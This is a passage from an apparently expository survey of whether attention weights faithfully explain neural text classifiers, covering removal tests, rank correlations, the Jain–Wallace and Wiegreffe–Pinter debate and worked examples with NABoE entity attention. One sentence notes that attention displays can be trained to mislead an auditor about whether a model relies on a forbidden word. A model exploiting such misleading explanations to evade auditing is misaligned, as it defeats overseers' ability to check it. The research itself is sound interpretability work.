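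In the invented story, the margin is −0.78, so the classifier chooses *money-fx* over *interest*. Removing Interest rate, the entity with the largest weight, moves the margin further towards *money-fx*, to −1.94, because almost all of its attention shifts to Exchange rate. Removing Exchange rate moves the margin to +0.20 and flips the decision to *interest*. A test that removed only the top entity would miss the entity the decision depends on.

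The formula for $M'$ also shows which removals can flip a decision. Since $1-\alpha_j$ is positive, the margin changes sign only if the entity's contribution has the same sign as the margin and is larger in magnitude. Exchange rate contributes −0.89 to a margin of −0.78, so removing it flips the decision. Interest rate contributes +0.11, which favours the losing class, so removing it cannot flip the decision. With eight classes, as in R8, the same condition applies to the winner's margin over each rival. The result of every such test can therefore be predicted from the contributions without running the classifier again.

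These calculations remove the entity only from the attention step. Deleting the words "interest rate" from the story would also change the other entities' attention weights.

### Removing items until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. A better ranking should require fewer removals. Besides ranking by attention, they tried a random order, the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and the product of that gradient and the weight. They excluded documents whose decision stayed the same even after every item was removed.

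In networks with an encoder, the attention order usually needed fewer removals than the random order to change the decision, but often more than the gradient order. In all 16 of these models, the documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of the models, the gradient order needed fewer in more than half of all test documents. Some networks changed their decision only after nearly all of a typical document's items were removed, even though a few large weights had seemed to explain it.

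In networks without an encoder, by contrast, decisions flipped after far fewer removals, and the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. Even with the slowest of the four orders, only 12.4% of Amazon reviews required removing more than half the words to flip the decision. These networks were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent networks that also applied attention directly to words.

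Random removal also flipped decisions sooner, which suggests that the decisions were easier to change, so the faster flips alone do not show that attention was a better guide. Comparing removal orders within one network gives safer evidence, and it supports attention as a rough guide to importance in models like NABoE.

Ranking entities by the product of gradient and weight was often more efficient still, as the algebra above helps explain. Removing several entities at once flips a two-class decision when their contributions add up to more than the margin. In a two-class averaging model, the gradient with respect to an attention weight is proportional to the entity's own margin, so the product ranks entities by contribution. Removing the largest contributions first therefore flips the decision in the fewest possible steps. This is not guaranteed with five or ten classes, because the strongest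 rival class can change as entities are removed.

In the invented story, ranking by the product or by the gradient puts Exchange rate first, and removing it alone flips the decision. Ranking by attention puts Interest rate first and Exchange rate second. Removing both leaves only the riverbank, which favours neither class.

Tables of top entities depend on the first item in each ranking. Serrano and Smith also compared these items in all 24 of their models. In 14 models, the item with the largest attention weight flipped the decision more often than the item with the largest gradient. The item with the largest product of the two flipped it more often than the most attended item in every model. This supports building such tables from contributions.

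*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention as an explanation when there are saliency methods, which are designed to measure the importance of inputs. Lopardo and colleagues analyze a one-layer attention classifier mathematically and similarly conclude that gradients, and methods that alter the input, give more insight than attention weights alone. These methods take extra computation in a large network, but there is little reason to stop at the attention weight in NABoE-entity, since one more multiplication gives the entity's contribution.

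### Importance measures also disagree with each other

All these tests assume that gradients or deletions are a reasonable standard for judging attention. Jain and Wallace do not treat either as "ground truth", and they admit that no one can say how strong the correlation ought to be. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) shows that one can remove most of an input, word by word, while the network keeps its prediction and nearly all its confidence. A network that stays confident about a few leftover words may react strangely to other altered texts too, which is a reason for caution about deletion tests.

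Jain and Wallace defend their comparison by pointing out that in recurrent networks, gradients and leave-one-out importance agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. The average τ was more than 0.2 higher, except on sentence pairs. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) checked whether this holds more widely. They compared attention with LIME, which fits a simpler model around one document, and with four other measures. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one, and DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values for those two inputs. The other two are versions of SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing out credit.

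They used a recurrent network and DistilBERT, a small transformer, on five collections. The table gives the average τ, excluding pairs in which one measure is built on the other.

| Network | Measures with each other | Measures with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT | 0.11 | 0.17 |

In the transformer, attention agreed with the five other measures slightly better than those measures agreed with one another, so if low agreement disqualified attention, it would disqualify the others too. Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement is not a suitable way to evaluate explanations.

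Their argument is weaker for the networks that Jain and Wallace studied. The full results in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) show that, for the recurrent network on IMDB film reviews, unrelated measures agreed much more with each other (τ of 0.56 to 0.74) than with attention (0.20 to 0.25). However, the network was no more accurate on these reviews with learned attention (87.2%) than with uniform attention (87.4%), so this is another task for which it barely needed learned attention weights.

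Neely and colleagues suggest trying several methods and checking which explanations fit human intuition for the case at hand. This would select explanations that are plausible but not necessarily faithful. Their earlier advice, to use tests designed to diagnose particular faults in a method, is better for finding out what the classifier relied on.

Other studies have found similar disagreement. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports rank correlations on AG News of about 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and other methods, and 0.2 to 0.4 between a version of SHAP and other methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines six methods on two BERT-type classifiers and finds that some of the methods systematically favour certain positions in the text or certain words and punctuation marks. If a method often ranks a comma first, either the classifier relies on commas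 or the method is at fault, and we can't tell which from the ranking alone.

Measures can also disagree because they measure different things. The invented story is small enough to show this exactly. The last row of the table gives each entity's Shapley value, which is its average effect on the margin when we add entities to the story one at a time, across every possible order. A story without entities has a margin of zero.

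| Measure | Interest rate | Exchange rate | Bank (geography) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.542 | 0.444 | 0.013 |
| Contribution to margin | +0.11 | −0.89 | 0 |
| Margin after removing the entity | −1.94 | +0.20 | −0.79 |
| Probability of *money-fx* after removal | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Shapley value | +0.69 | −1.48 | +0.01 |

Every row is correct, but the rows rank the entities differently. Removing Interest rate changes the margin by about 1.2, compared with 1.0 for Exchange rate, but removing Exchange rate changes the probability more. Interest rate has a small contribution, meaning it added little to the average, but removing it has a large effect because its attention then shifts to Exchange rate.

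The rows below the first do agree on which class each of the two main entities favoured, which the attention weights cannot show.

### Tiny weights and repeated evidence

Kendall's tau weights every pair of items equally, so it is a poor test of agreement on the few items that people look at. Suppose that attention and another measure agree on the ten most important words of a 100-word document and their order, but rank the other 90 at random. Of the 4,950 pairs, only the 945 that include a top word are certain to have the same order in both rankings. The expected τ is 945/4,950, or about 0.19, even though the two explanations would look the same to a reader.

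τ can also be high when the two rankings disagree about which word matters most. If they differ only in that the top ten words are in reverse order, just 45 pairs disagree and τ is 0.98, but the document's entry in a table of top entities would depend on the measure used. Neely and colleagues show a real example of the opposite case, a film-review sentence for which most methods highlighted roughly the same words although their average τ was 0.01.

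Jain and Wallace acknowledge that noise from unimportant words may have lowered the correlations they report. They argue that this noise should have affected the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out importance just as much, and should also have lowered the correlations for averaging networks. This is a good argument that noise isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out, as they acknowledge, that attention agrees closely with the other measures on the top few words.

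Repeated evidence causes a different problem, mainly for tests that remove items. If either OPEC or Petroleum alone is enough to put a story under *crude*, removing one at a time makes both look unimportant. This probably explains some of the nine in ten decisions that did not change when their top sentence was removed. In those cases, the top sentence may still have been a good explanation.

In a related test, researchers mask the words that a measure ranks highest, retrain the model and see how much accuracy falls. A faithful measure may do badly on this test because the retrained model can switch to near-equivalents of the masked words. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) therefore proposes masking a small share of the words, retraining, recomputing the importance scores and repeating. Once OPEC is masked, a faithful measure should rank Petroleum higher,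 so that the next round masks it. However, each round requires a new model, and the final scores describe a series of retrained models instead of the one that made the original decisions.

### Attention and information about the output

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, repeated the comparison but used mutual information as the standard instead. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They ranked the vectors entering the attention step in each document by weight. They then made one pool of vectors for each rank, drawn from all documents, and estimated how much information each pool carried about the model's output.

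They compared the two rankings with a version of τ that penalises mismatches near the top more heavily. The average correlation over tasks and encoders was 0.80 for additive attention, the type in Jain and Wallace's main results, 0.74 for a version with more layers, and 0.45 for dot-product attention. Additive attention on a bidirectional LSTM reached 0.92, even though most of the datasets were ones on which Jain and Wallace had found weak correlations with this kind of network.

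The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Pooling thousands of documents averages out the noise in single ones, so a high figure shows that top-ranked vectors are the most informative in general, but not that the top-ranked vector was the most informative in a particular document. Wen and colleagues also studied the vectors the LSTM produces, which may contain information from many words, and acknowledge that linking their results back to the words would need further work. A vector can also carry information about the output even if the classifier gets that information from somewhere else.

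One of their experiments shows that training the attention step creates much of the correlation. When they kept a trained network's vectors and trained a new attention step, the correlation stayed the same or rose slightly. When they fixed the attention weights and trained the rest of the network from scratch, the correlation fell on every dataset, by as much as 1.70 on one question-answering task.

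Wen and colleagues also found that the order of the weights was uninformative when the weights were close together. When they replaced softmax with a function that tends to spread the weights further apart, the correlation rose or stayed the same in 85 of 99 settings. In the invented story, the weights of 0.54 and 0.44 are too close for their order to mean much. Tables of top entities could therefore leave out documents in which no entity's weight is clearly the highest.

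The low figure for dot-product attention is a reason for caution about NABoE. NABoE uses cosine, which is a dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors, so it is closer to dot-product attention than to additive attention. But the result may not carry over, because NABoE compares each entity with the document's own words, while this study's dot-product classifier used a single trained vector for all documents.

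### Attention, gradients and Shapley values in transformers

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) compared attention with newer alternatives on BERT classifiers in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*. BERT adds a special token to each text, and the classifier uses this token's final vector. They first ranked words by the attention from this token to each word, summed across the network's layers. For a second ranking, they multiplied each of these attention weights by its gradient, setting negative gradients to zero so that only support for the class counted. They also included SHAP and a random ranking.

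One test keeps the top 20% of words, masks the rest and uses an F1 score to measure how well the new predictions match the original ones. Another, called comprehensiveness, masks the top words and measures how much the probability of the original class falls, averaged over several cut-offs. A higher score is better in both tests.

| Ranking | AG News, F1 | AG News, comprehensiveness | IMDB, F1 | IMDB, comprehensiveness |
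|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.746 | 0.020 | 0.570 | 0.039 |
| Attention | 0.897 | 0.087 | 0.752 | 0.133 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.928 | 0.144 | 0.812 | 0.236 |
| SHAP | 0.936 | 0.163 | 0.859 | 0.178 |

Attention did far better than random in all four columns, and multiplying it by the gradient improved the result in each. On AG News, attention achieved about 80% of SHAP's gain over random in F1, but less than half of SHAP's gain in comprehensiveness. Attention was therefore better at finding enough words to support a prediction than at finding all the words the prediction depended on.

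These tests may favour SHAP because they mask words and observe the output, which is close to how SHAP calculates its scores. Even so, attention times gradient beat SHAP in comprehensiveness on the long IMDB reviews, perhaps because SHAP estimates its scores from a sample of masked texts and a long review has many more possible combinations of masked words. Attention times gradient also takes much less compute, since it needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while SHAP needs many runs for each document.

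## Different attention weights that give the same prediction

Jain and Wallace also tested attention weights other than those a model had produced. Their classifier scored one negative film review at 0.01, with the largest weight on "waste". They found a second set of weights that emphasised entirely different words, chiefly "was", and still produced a score of 0.01. They argue that if the classifier gives the same answer with either set, nobody can say it gave that answer because of the weight on "waste".

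### Measuring the two changes

Testing this argument on thousands of documents requires one measure for the change in output and another for the change in weights. For the output, Jain and Wallace used the same measure as when they left words out, total variation distance (TVD):

$$\text{TVD}(p, p') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - p'_c| .$$

With two classes, TVD is the change in the probability of either class. If a review's probability of being positive goes from 0.01 to 0.03, the TVD is 0.02.

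For the weights they used Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each set of weights with the average of the two:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \alpha') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_i \ln\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha'_i \ln\frac{\alpha'_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{\alpha_i + \alpha'_i}{2} .$$

JSD is 0 for identical weights. Its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69, which it reaches only if no word has weight in both sets. Moving half of every word's weight onto words that had none gives a JSD of about 0.22, and a JSD of 0.4 requires moving nearly four fifths.

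### Shuffling the weights

In the simpler of their two tests, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network's word vectors for each test document, shuffled the attention weights among the words, and ran the final classifier on the new average. They did this 100 times per document and took the median TVD, which was 0.006 for the "waste" review.

Shuffling the attention weights hardly changes the output when the weights are nearly equal, so the experiment compared each document's median change in output across shuffles with its largest weight. In a long document, almost every shuffle moves the largest weight to a different word, so the output should change a lot if the original word decides the prediction. In many documents the output barely changed, even though one word had a large weight.

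The median change can be small even when some shuffles change the prediction, especially in short lists. The invented story about interest rates and exchange rates has three entities, so there are six ways to assign its weights of 0.542, 0.444 and 0.013. Three of the five new assignments leave the probability of *money-fx* within 0.07 of its original 0.69. The other two give Exchange rate the weight of 0.013, and the prediction changes to *interest*. The median change over all six assignments, including the original, is only 0.05.

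### Searching for the most different weights

Shuffling tries weights at random. In their other test, Jain and Wallace searched each document for the weights that differed most from the model's own but gave almost the same output:

$$\text{maximize } \text{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}(p', p) \le 0.01 .$$

For question answering, which has many possible answers, they raised the limit to 0.05. They looked for several alternatives at once and rewarded differences among them. The word vectors and the final classifier again stayed fixed.

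For many documents, the search found alternative weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum of 0.69. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when the largest original weight was high. For example, in a 20 Newsgroups post about baserunning in baseball, the alternative weights changed the output by only 0.001.

*Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports a similar result for translation. The network often produced the same output word even when the researchers replaced its attention weights with contradictory ones.

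The clearest exception was recognising diabetes in hospital records. When the network predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal, and the search found only alternative weights close to the original ones. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are very reliable signs of the disease, so the predicted probability drops if those words lose their weight.

For patients without diabetes, the search easily found very different weights. This asymmetry is to be expected, because the class is defined by an absence of evidence. A record that never mentions diabetes has no particular word that shows the patient doesn't have it. The attention weights must still add up to 1, but which words receive them makes little difference to the prediction.

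The limit of 0.01 also allows larger changes in the class scores when the classifier is almost certain. The "waste" review started with a probability of 0.01, so any weights that kept it at or below 0.02 passed, including weights that made the classifier far more certain that the review was negative. The margin between the two class scores, initially about 4.6 points, could fall to 3.9 or rise without limit. For a review with a probability of 0.5, the margin could move by only 0.04 points in either direction. Some of the alternative weights may therefore have changed the class scores considerably while staying within the limit.

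### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out importance convincing but disputed these tests of alternative weights. Their main objection is that the network computes attention weights with parameters learned together with its word vectors and final classifier. Jain and Wallace bypassed this computation and inserted weights that the network might never have produced for any text. The tests therefore show how the final classifier responds to other weights, but not that the trained model could have attended to other words.

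Jain and Wallace had already granted part of this in the conference version of their paper, where they write that the alternative weights "may themselves be unlikely under the attention module parameters". In a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) recount how the debate continued in blog posts. Jain agreed that researchers should study the attention model as a whole rather than one display of its weights, but asked why they then show such displays for a handful of examples, which is a fair question for anyone who publishes a table of top entities.

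Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention weights can explain a prediction even if other weights would have produced it. In their view, attention provides one possible explanation, not the only one. The classifier computed the review's score from the weights it actually had, and the alternatives played no part in it.

If different attention weights give the same prediction, the original weights weren't needed for it. Jain and Wallace's tests are better evidence about whether the output depended on those particular weights than about which weights the program used. Jain accepted in the blog exchange that a decision can have several valid causes, but doubted that attention shows which one the model used. That doubt is reasonable for a recurrent network, because the vector at a word such as "was" may already contain information from other words. In NABoE-entity, each entity's contribution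 follows directly from its weight and vector, so we can say exactly how the program reached its score.

A third objection is that the search was easy. A two-class classifier reduces its input to a single number, and an average IMDB review has 179 words, so the search can adjust 179 weights to match that one number. It can also treat each document separately, so it doesn't need a rule that works on more than one. Wiegreffe and Pinter are therefore not surprised that Jain and Wallace found different weights that gave the same prediction, and point out that shuffling the weights had more effect in question answering over CNN articles, where the output is less restricted.

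Some alternative attention weights gave nearly the same explanation as the originals. According to Wiegreffe and Pinter, the alternatives in the published question-answering examples put the weight on another occurrence of the right word. In the example about where Sandra is, both input sentences end in "garden". Moving weight from one "garden" to the other produces a high JSD, but a reader would learn much the same from either.

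Finally, Jain and Wallace gave no baseline for how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same recurrent network eight more times with different random seeds and compared the attention weights with those of the original. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, the film-review sentences, but varied widely on hospital records of patients without diabetes. It is therefore less impressive that a deliberate search can find very different weights for those records.

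This result can also be used as evidence against attention weights. If equally good networks weight the words in the same record differently, one network's weights are weak evidence of which words the task requires. They could still correctly show which words that network relies on, since accurate models can rely on different inputs.

### A second network trained to attend elsewhere

Wiegreffe and Pinter then built a version of the search that meets their own objections. They trained a complete second network to give nearly the same predictions as the original but with attention weights as different as possible. One set of parameters had to do this for every document. For each training document, the quantity to minimise was

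$$L = \text{TVD}(p_{\text{second}}, p_{\text{original}}) - \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i^{\text{second}} \ln\frac{\alpha_i^{\text{second}}}{\alpha_i^{\text{original}}} .$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that, unlike JSD, has no upper limit. The number λ sets how much a difference in attention counts relative to a difference in predictions. When λ is 0, training only matches the predictions, and a larger λ pushes the attention weights further apart.

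For each collection, the table gives the most accurate second network among those with an average JSD of at least 0.4. The F1 scores are percentages.

| Collection | F1, original | F1, second network | Change in output (TVD) | Difference in attention (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, diabetes | 77.5 | 77.5 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Hospital records, anemia | 93.8 | 94.2 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
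| SST | 83.1 | 82.3 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 90.2 | 90.6 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

So a trained model can produce very different attention weights with almost the same predictions, without anyone setting the weights by hand. The changes in output are even smaller than they appear, because the second networks didn't match the originals perfectly even with no pressure on attention (λ = 0). On IMDB, the average TVD was already 0.011 at that setting. Raising λ to 0.001 increased it to 0.022, while the JSD rose from 0.043 to 0.615, which is about what results from moving 96% of the weight onto words that had none. The F1 score was 90.5, slightly above the original's.

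However, the networks with λ at 0 only had to match the original's predictions, and their attention weights also came out close to the original's, with an average JSD between 0.04 and 0.10 on the four collections. This is evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, since there would otherwise be no obvious reason for the similarity.

Diabetes again differed from the film reviews. With the largest λ, the second network's attention on Diabetes was almost completely different from the original's, and its F1 score fell to 64.3. A network with uniform attention scored higher, at 70.6, so attending to the wrong words was worse than attending to all words equally. On IMDB, the same setting lowered the score only to 88.5, still above the 87.9 for uniform attention.

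Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the change in output against the difference in attention. If attention is easy to manipulate, the output should change little until the difference in attention is large. Most of their curves had this shape, which they accepted as support for Jain and Wallace's claim, but the curve for patients with diabetes rose much earlier than the others. Their trained networks could not match the per-document search, which found larger differences in attention for smaller changes in output. They called the impression left by that search "a considerable exaggeration".

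In the IMDB phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the per-document search put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the second network still gave several words weights above 0.1. The review's score was above 0.998 in each case.

In a later presentation with Jain, Wiegreffe interpreted the same plots more cautiously. A steep curve is supposed to show that attention is hard to manipulate, but they note that the plots could also be read as showing that all the changes in output are small and that random seeds alone cause a lot of variation in attention. That reading would count against using the weights as faithful explanations.

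### Giving the weights to a simpler model

The second network's attention weights may not be as good a guide to the text as the first's, even though the two networks make nearly the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared the two sets of weights by giving each to a simple model that processes each word separately. The model had to use those weights in both training and testing, and could learn only how to score the words. If the weights emphasise informative words, the simple model should do well.

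| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 69.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| From the original recurrent network | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| From the second recurrent network | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

On all four collections, the simple model did better with the original network's weights than with weights it learned itself, though only by 0.7 points on SST. On IMDB, its F1 score was 90.5 with the original weights and 70.0 with the alternative ones, even though the second network, which produced the alternative weights, had itself scored 90.5. Equal weights would have worked much better than the alternative ones.

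The Anemia dataset is the exception. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the data, which have more positive than negative examples and a few words that strongly indicate the positive class. The second network's weights also stayed closer to the original's on this dataset, with a JSD of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 on the others.

They conclude that trained attention contains a measure of word importance that does not depend on one model. The results support the weaker claim that heavily weighted words tend to be informative about the correct label. They are less clear evidence about what the original network relied on, because the simple model is a different model and its F1 score measures how well it predicts the correct labels. The weights can also carry information from the whole text, because the recurrent network computed them after reading it. A simple model that receives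 them benefits from that reading even though it processes each word separately. Looking back on the 2019 work in their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe describe the test more modestly, as a way to judge how words correlate with the output.

The gap between 90.5 and 70.0 on IMDB also supports Jain and Wallace's concern. The second network classifies reviews as well as the original, but its attention weights fall on words that predict the label poorly. Displaying these weights over the text would mislead readers about which words mattered.

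Wen and colleagues repeated the test with their own measure of how much information the vectors entering the attention step carry about the output. Even when they pushed attention away from the original weights, the larger weights still tended to fall on the more informative vectors. This fits with Wiegreffe and Pinter's result if training moved information as well as attention. The second network may have learned to store the evidence at the positions where it now puts weight. Its weights would then be a fairly good guide to which vectors are informative, but a poor guide to which words are.

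An ordinary developer has no reason to train a network this way, but someone with something to hide might. Later work found that displays of attention weights can mislead an auditor about whether a model relies on a forbidden word.

### What each side conceded

Jain and Wallace revised their paper after the conference and thanked Wiegreffe and Pinter for their comments. They changed their statement that alternative weights "often have no effect on model output" to say "modest effects". They also restricted their warning more clearly to recurrent networks and added that attention in simple averaging networks, the kind closest to NABoE, does better on both of their criteria.

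In the revision, Jain and Wallace also admit that the search may be finding other explanations that are just as plausible. Attention would then point to enough evidence for the decision, but not to all of it. They accept that this may be good enough in some settings, though they would prefer a model to highlight every plausible explanation.

The abstract of the revised version still states without qualification that standard attention modules "do not provide meaningful explanations". The revised version also adds the claim that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the output on the film review. This seems too strong, because two words can both contribute to a score, and each can be enough without the other.

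Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that very different attention weights can be found for recurrent networks on some tasks. They wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". Under a strict definition of explanation, they accepted the demand that the weights be unique, because studying a model's attention does not reveal how it gets from input to output if it can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction. If an explanation only has to be plausible, they consider this demand mistaken and would ask human judges instead.

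The remaining disagreement is therefore largely about what an explanation has to do. In AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter warned against "a one-size-fits-all stance" and encouraged researchers to run the tests on their own model and task. By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in recurrent networks can be a faithful explanation, depending on the data and the model. They also said attention was no longer very useful for explaining single predictions on the harder tasks that researchers had come to care about.

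### How entities can trade weight

Lopardo and colleagues observe that both sides base their positions mainly on experiments. For a model as simple as NABoE-entity, algebra can show how much freedom the weights have. Suppose a document has $K$ entities and there are $C$ classes. Since only differences between class scores affect the probabilities, $C-1$ differences determine all of them. Each is a weighted sum of the entities' own margins. Since the weights must also add up to 1, any alternative weights have to satisfy $C$ equations with $K$ unknowns. When $K$ is larger than $C$, this leaves at least

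$$K - C$$

independent ways to change the weights without changing any probability at all. In R8, which has eight classes, a story with 30 entities has at least 22. A two-class review with 179 words has 177, which is Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about the single number in exact form. The count assumes that every weight is above zero, as softmax guarantees, so that each can move at least slightly up or down.

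The invented story has three entities and two classes that matter, so there is one way to change its weights. At one end of the range, they look like this:

| Weights | Interest rate | Exchange rate | Bank (geography) | Probability of *money-fx* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.542 | 0.444 | 0.013 | 0.69 |
| Alternative | 0 | 0.390 | 0.610 | 0.69 |

The JSD between the two rows is 0.37, more than half the maximum. The riverbank now has the largest weight, but the prediction is exactly the same. By Jain and Wallace's argument, this would show that the original weights are not the reason for the decision.

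However, the weight of Exchange rate, the entity that decides the prediction, has hardly moved. Among all the weights that give this probability, Interest rate can have anything from 0 to 0.55, but Exchange rate has to stay between 0.39 and 0.45. Almost all the variation is in the weights of two entities that barely affect the prediction. A single JSD for the whole document doesn't show this. Reporting each entity's range of weights that leave the prediction unchanged would be more informative.

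Such ranges become wide when entities duplicate one another. If the story also contained Currency, with the same own margin of −2.0, Currency could take over all the weight of Exchange rate without any effect on the output. In general, if entities $i$ and $j$ have the same score $u_c$ for every class, then

$$\alpha_i u_c + \alpha_j u_c = (\alpha_i + \alpha_j)\, u_c ,$$

and only the sum of their weights matters. Kirlian and Kirlian photography, from the table of top entities, may be such a pair. Suppose their vectors score the same for every class and a post gives them weights of 0.50 and 0.05. Swapping the weights gives a JSD of 0.21 and puts a different entity at the top, but the explanation stays the same for any practical purpose. Adding up the weights of near-synonyms before comparing would keep such swaps from counting as alternative explanations.

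All this assumes that the weights can be set freely, but they are much less free in NABoE than in a recurrent network. If the entity and word vectors are fixed, the weights can be changed only by changing the two attention parameters, which apply to every document. In the invented story, these parameters are 4 for cosine and 2 for commonness. Lowering the weight of Interest rate to 0.01 and raising the riverbank's to 0.60 would require changing them to about −73 for cosine and 38 for commonness. A cosine parameter of −73 heavily favors entities that don't fit the document, so it would ruin the attention weights in most other stories. Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection therefore applies especially strongly to NABoE.

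Training can also move the vectors, so a second NABoE could differ more from the first. How much more is an open question, since Wiegreffe and Pinter trained second networks only with recurrent encoders. The models would most likely differ in the weights they give near-synonyms. The two Kirlian entities probably have similar vectors, and so similar cosines with the document, in which case commonness determines most of the difference between their weights. Which of them appears higher in the table may then depend mainly on how Wikipedia's editors linked the name.

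## When vectors already mix in their context

In a recurrent or transformer classifier, each attention weight applies to a position in the text. The vector at that position starts as the word's own embedding, but the encoder adds information from the surrounding words before the attention step multiplies the vector by the weight. A large weight on "OPEC" therefore shows that the classifier used the vector at OPEC's position, but the vector two words later may carry almost as much information about OPEC.

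### A three-word example

Suppose a story consists of the words "OPEC ministers met", and the classifier has to choose between *crude* and *trade*. OPEC's own vector favours *crude* by 3 points, and the other two words' vectors favour neither class. The encoder replaces each vector with a mixture of all three. Each row of the table is a position after encoding, and the first three columns of numbers give each original word's share of the mixture.

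| Position | OPEC | ministers | met | Attention weight | Margin for *crude* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| ministers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| met | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.26 |

If $M_{tj}$ is the share of word $j$ at position $t$, the word's share of the final average is

$$\beta_j = \sum_t \alpha_t M_{tj} .$$

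For OPEC this comes to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.60. OPEC accounts for the whole 1.8-point margin, although its position has the smallest weight. The verb "met" has 70% of the attention but favours neither class.

Contributions identified the decisive entity in NABoE, but they fail here too. The position of "met" accounts for 1.26 of the 1.80 points because the vector there comes mostly from OPEC.

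The two ways of removing a word also give different results. Setting the weight of OPEC's position to zero after encoding and rescaling the others lowers the margin only from 1.80 to 1.73, while deleting "OPEC" from the text lowers it to zero.

Mixing also makes the output less sensitive to the attention weights. In this example, the margin stays between 1.5 and 2.4 whatever the weights are, so the probability of *crude* stays between 0.82 and 0.92. Without the encoder, that probability could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95.

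Real encoders also apply non-linear steps, so researchers can only estimate such shares. NABoE avoids the problem because it looks up each entity's vector in a table. After training, OPEC has the same vector in every story, and the surrounding text can change only its weight.

M-BoE also gives an entity the same vector in every document, but the entity's weight depends on the cosine between that vector and a transformer's summary of the text. In NABoE, words and entities share a vector space from the start, whereas Nishikawa and colleagues took M-BoE's initial entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec and the summary from a separately trained language model. At first, then, there was no reason for the cosine to measure whether an entity was on topic, and the model had to learn that relation from 1,000 English training documents. Replacing the Wikipedia2Vec vectors with random ones lowered average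 accuracy modestly, from 74.1% to 73.0% with M-BERT and from 82.2% to 80.9% with XLM-R.

### Tying each vector to its own word

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tried to make recurrent networks keep each word's information at its own position. They argue that training a network only to classify whole texts gives it no reason to do so. They used a single-layer bidirectional LSTM like Jain and Wallace's, and added a penalty to the training objective for the distance between each encoded vector $h_t$ and the word's embedding $e_t$:

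$$L_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2 .$$

The number $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the attention weights were either made equal or shuffled, and the drop in F1 score was measured. The table gives averages over five runs with additive attention.

| Collection | F1, ordinary | Lost, equal weights | Lost, shuffled | F1, tied | Lost, equal weights | Lost, shuffled |
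|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 7.0 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 3.3 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball, hockey) | 90.9 | 9.8 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 39.7 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 56.2 | 43.3 |
| Hospital records, anemia | 92.4 | 21.6 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 31.4 | 27.6 |

The penalty lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points and made every network more sensitive to changed weights. On AG News, shuffling the weights lowered the ordinary network's score by 3.9 points and the tied network's by 14.6.

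Tutek and Šnajder explain the difference by running the final classifier on one position at a time, as if that position had all the attention. In ordinary networks, most single positions gave nearly the same answer as the whole text, as all three do in the OPEC example. On AG News, the average probability per position was 0.89 in the ordinary network and 0.62 in the tied one. Neutral words in the tied network stayed near 0.5, so its answer depended much more on which words received the weight.

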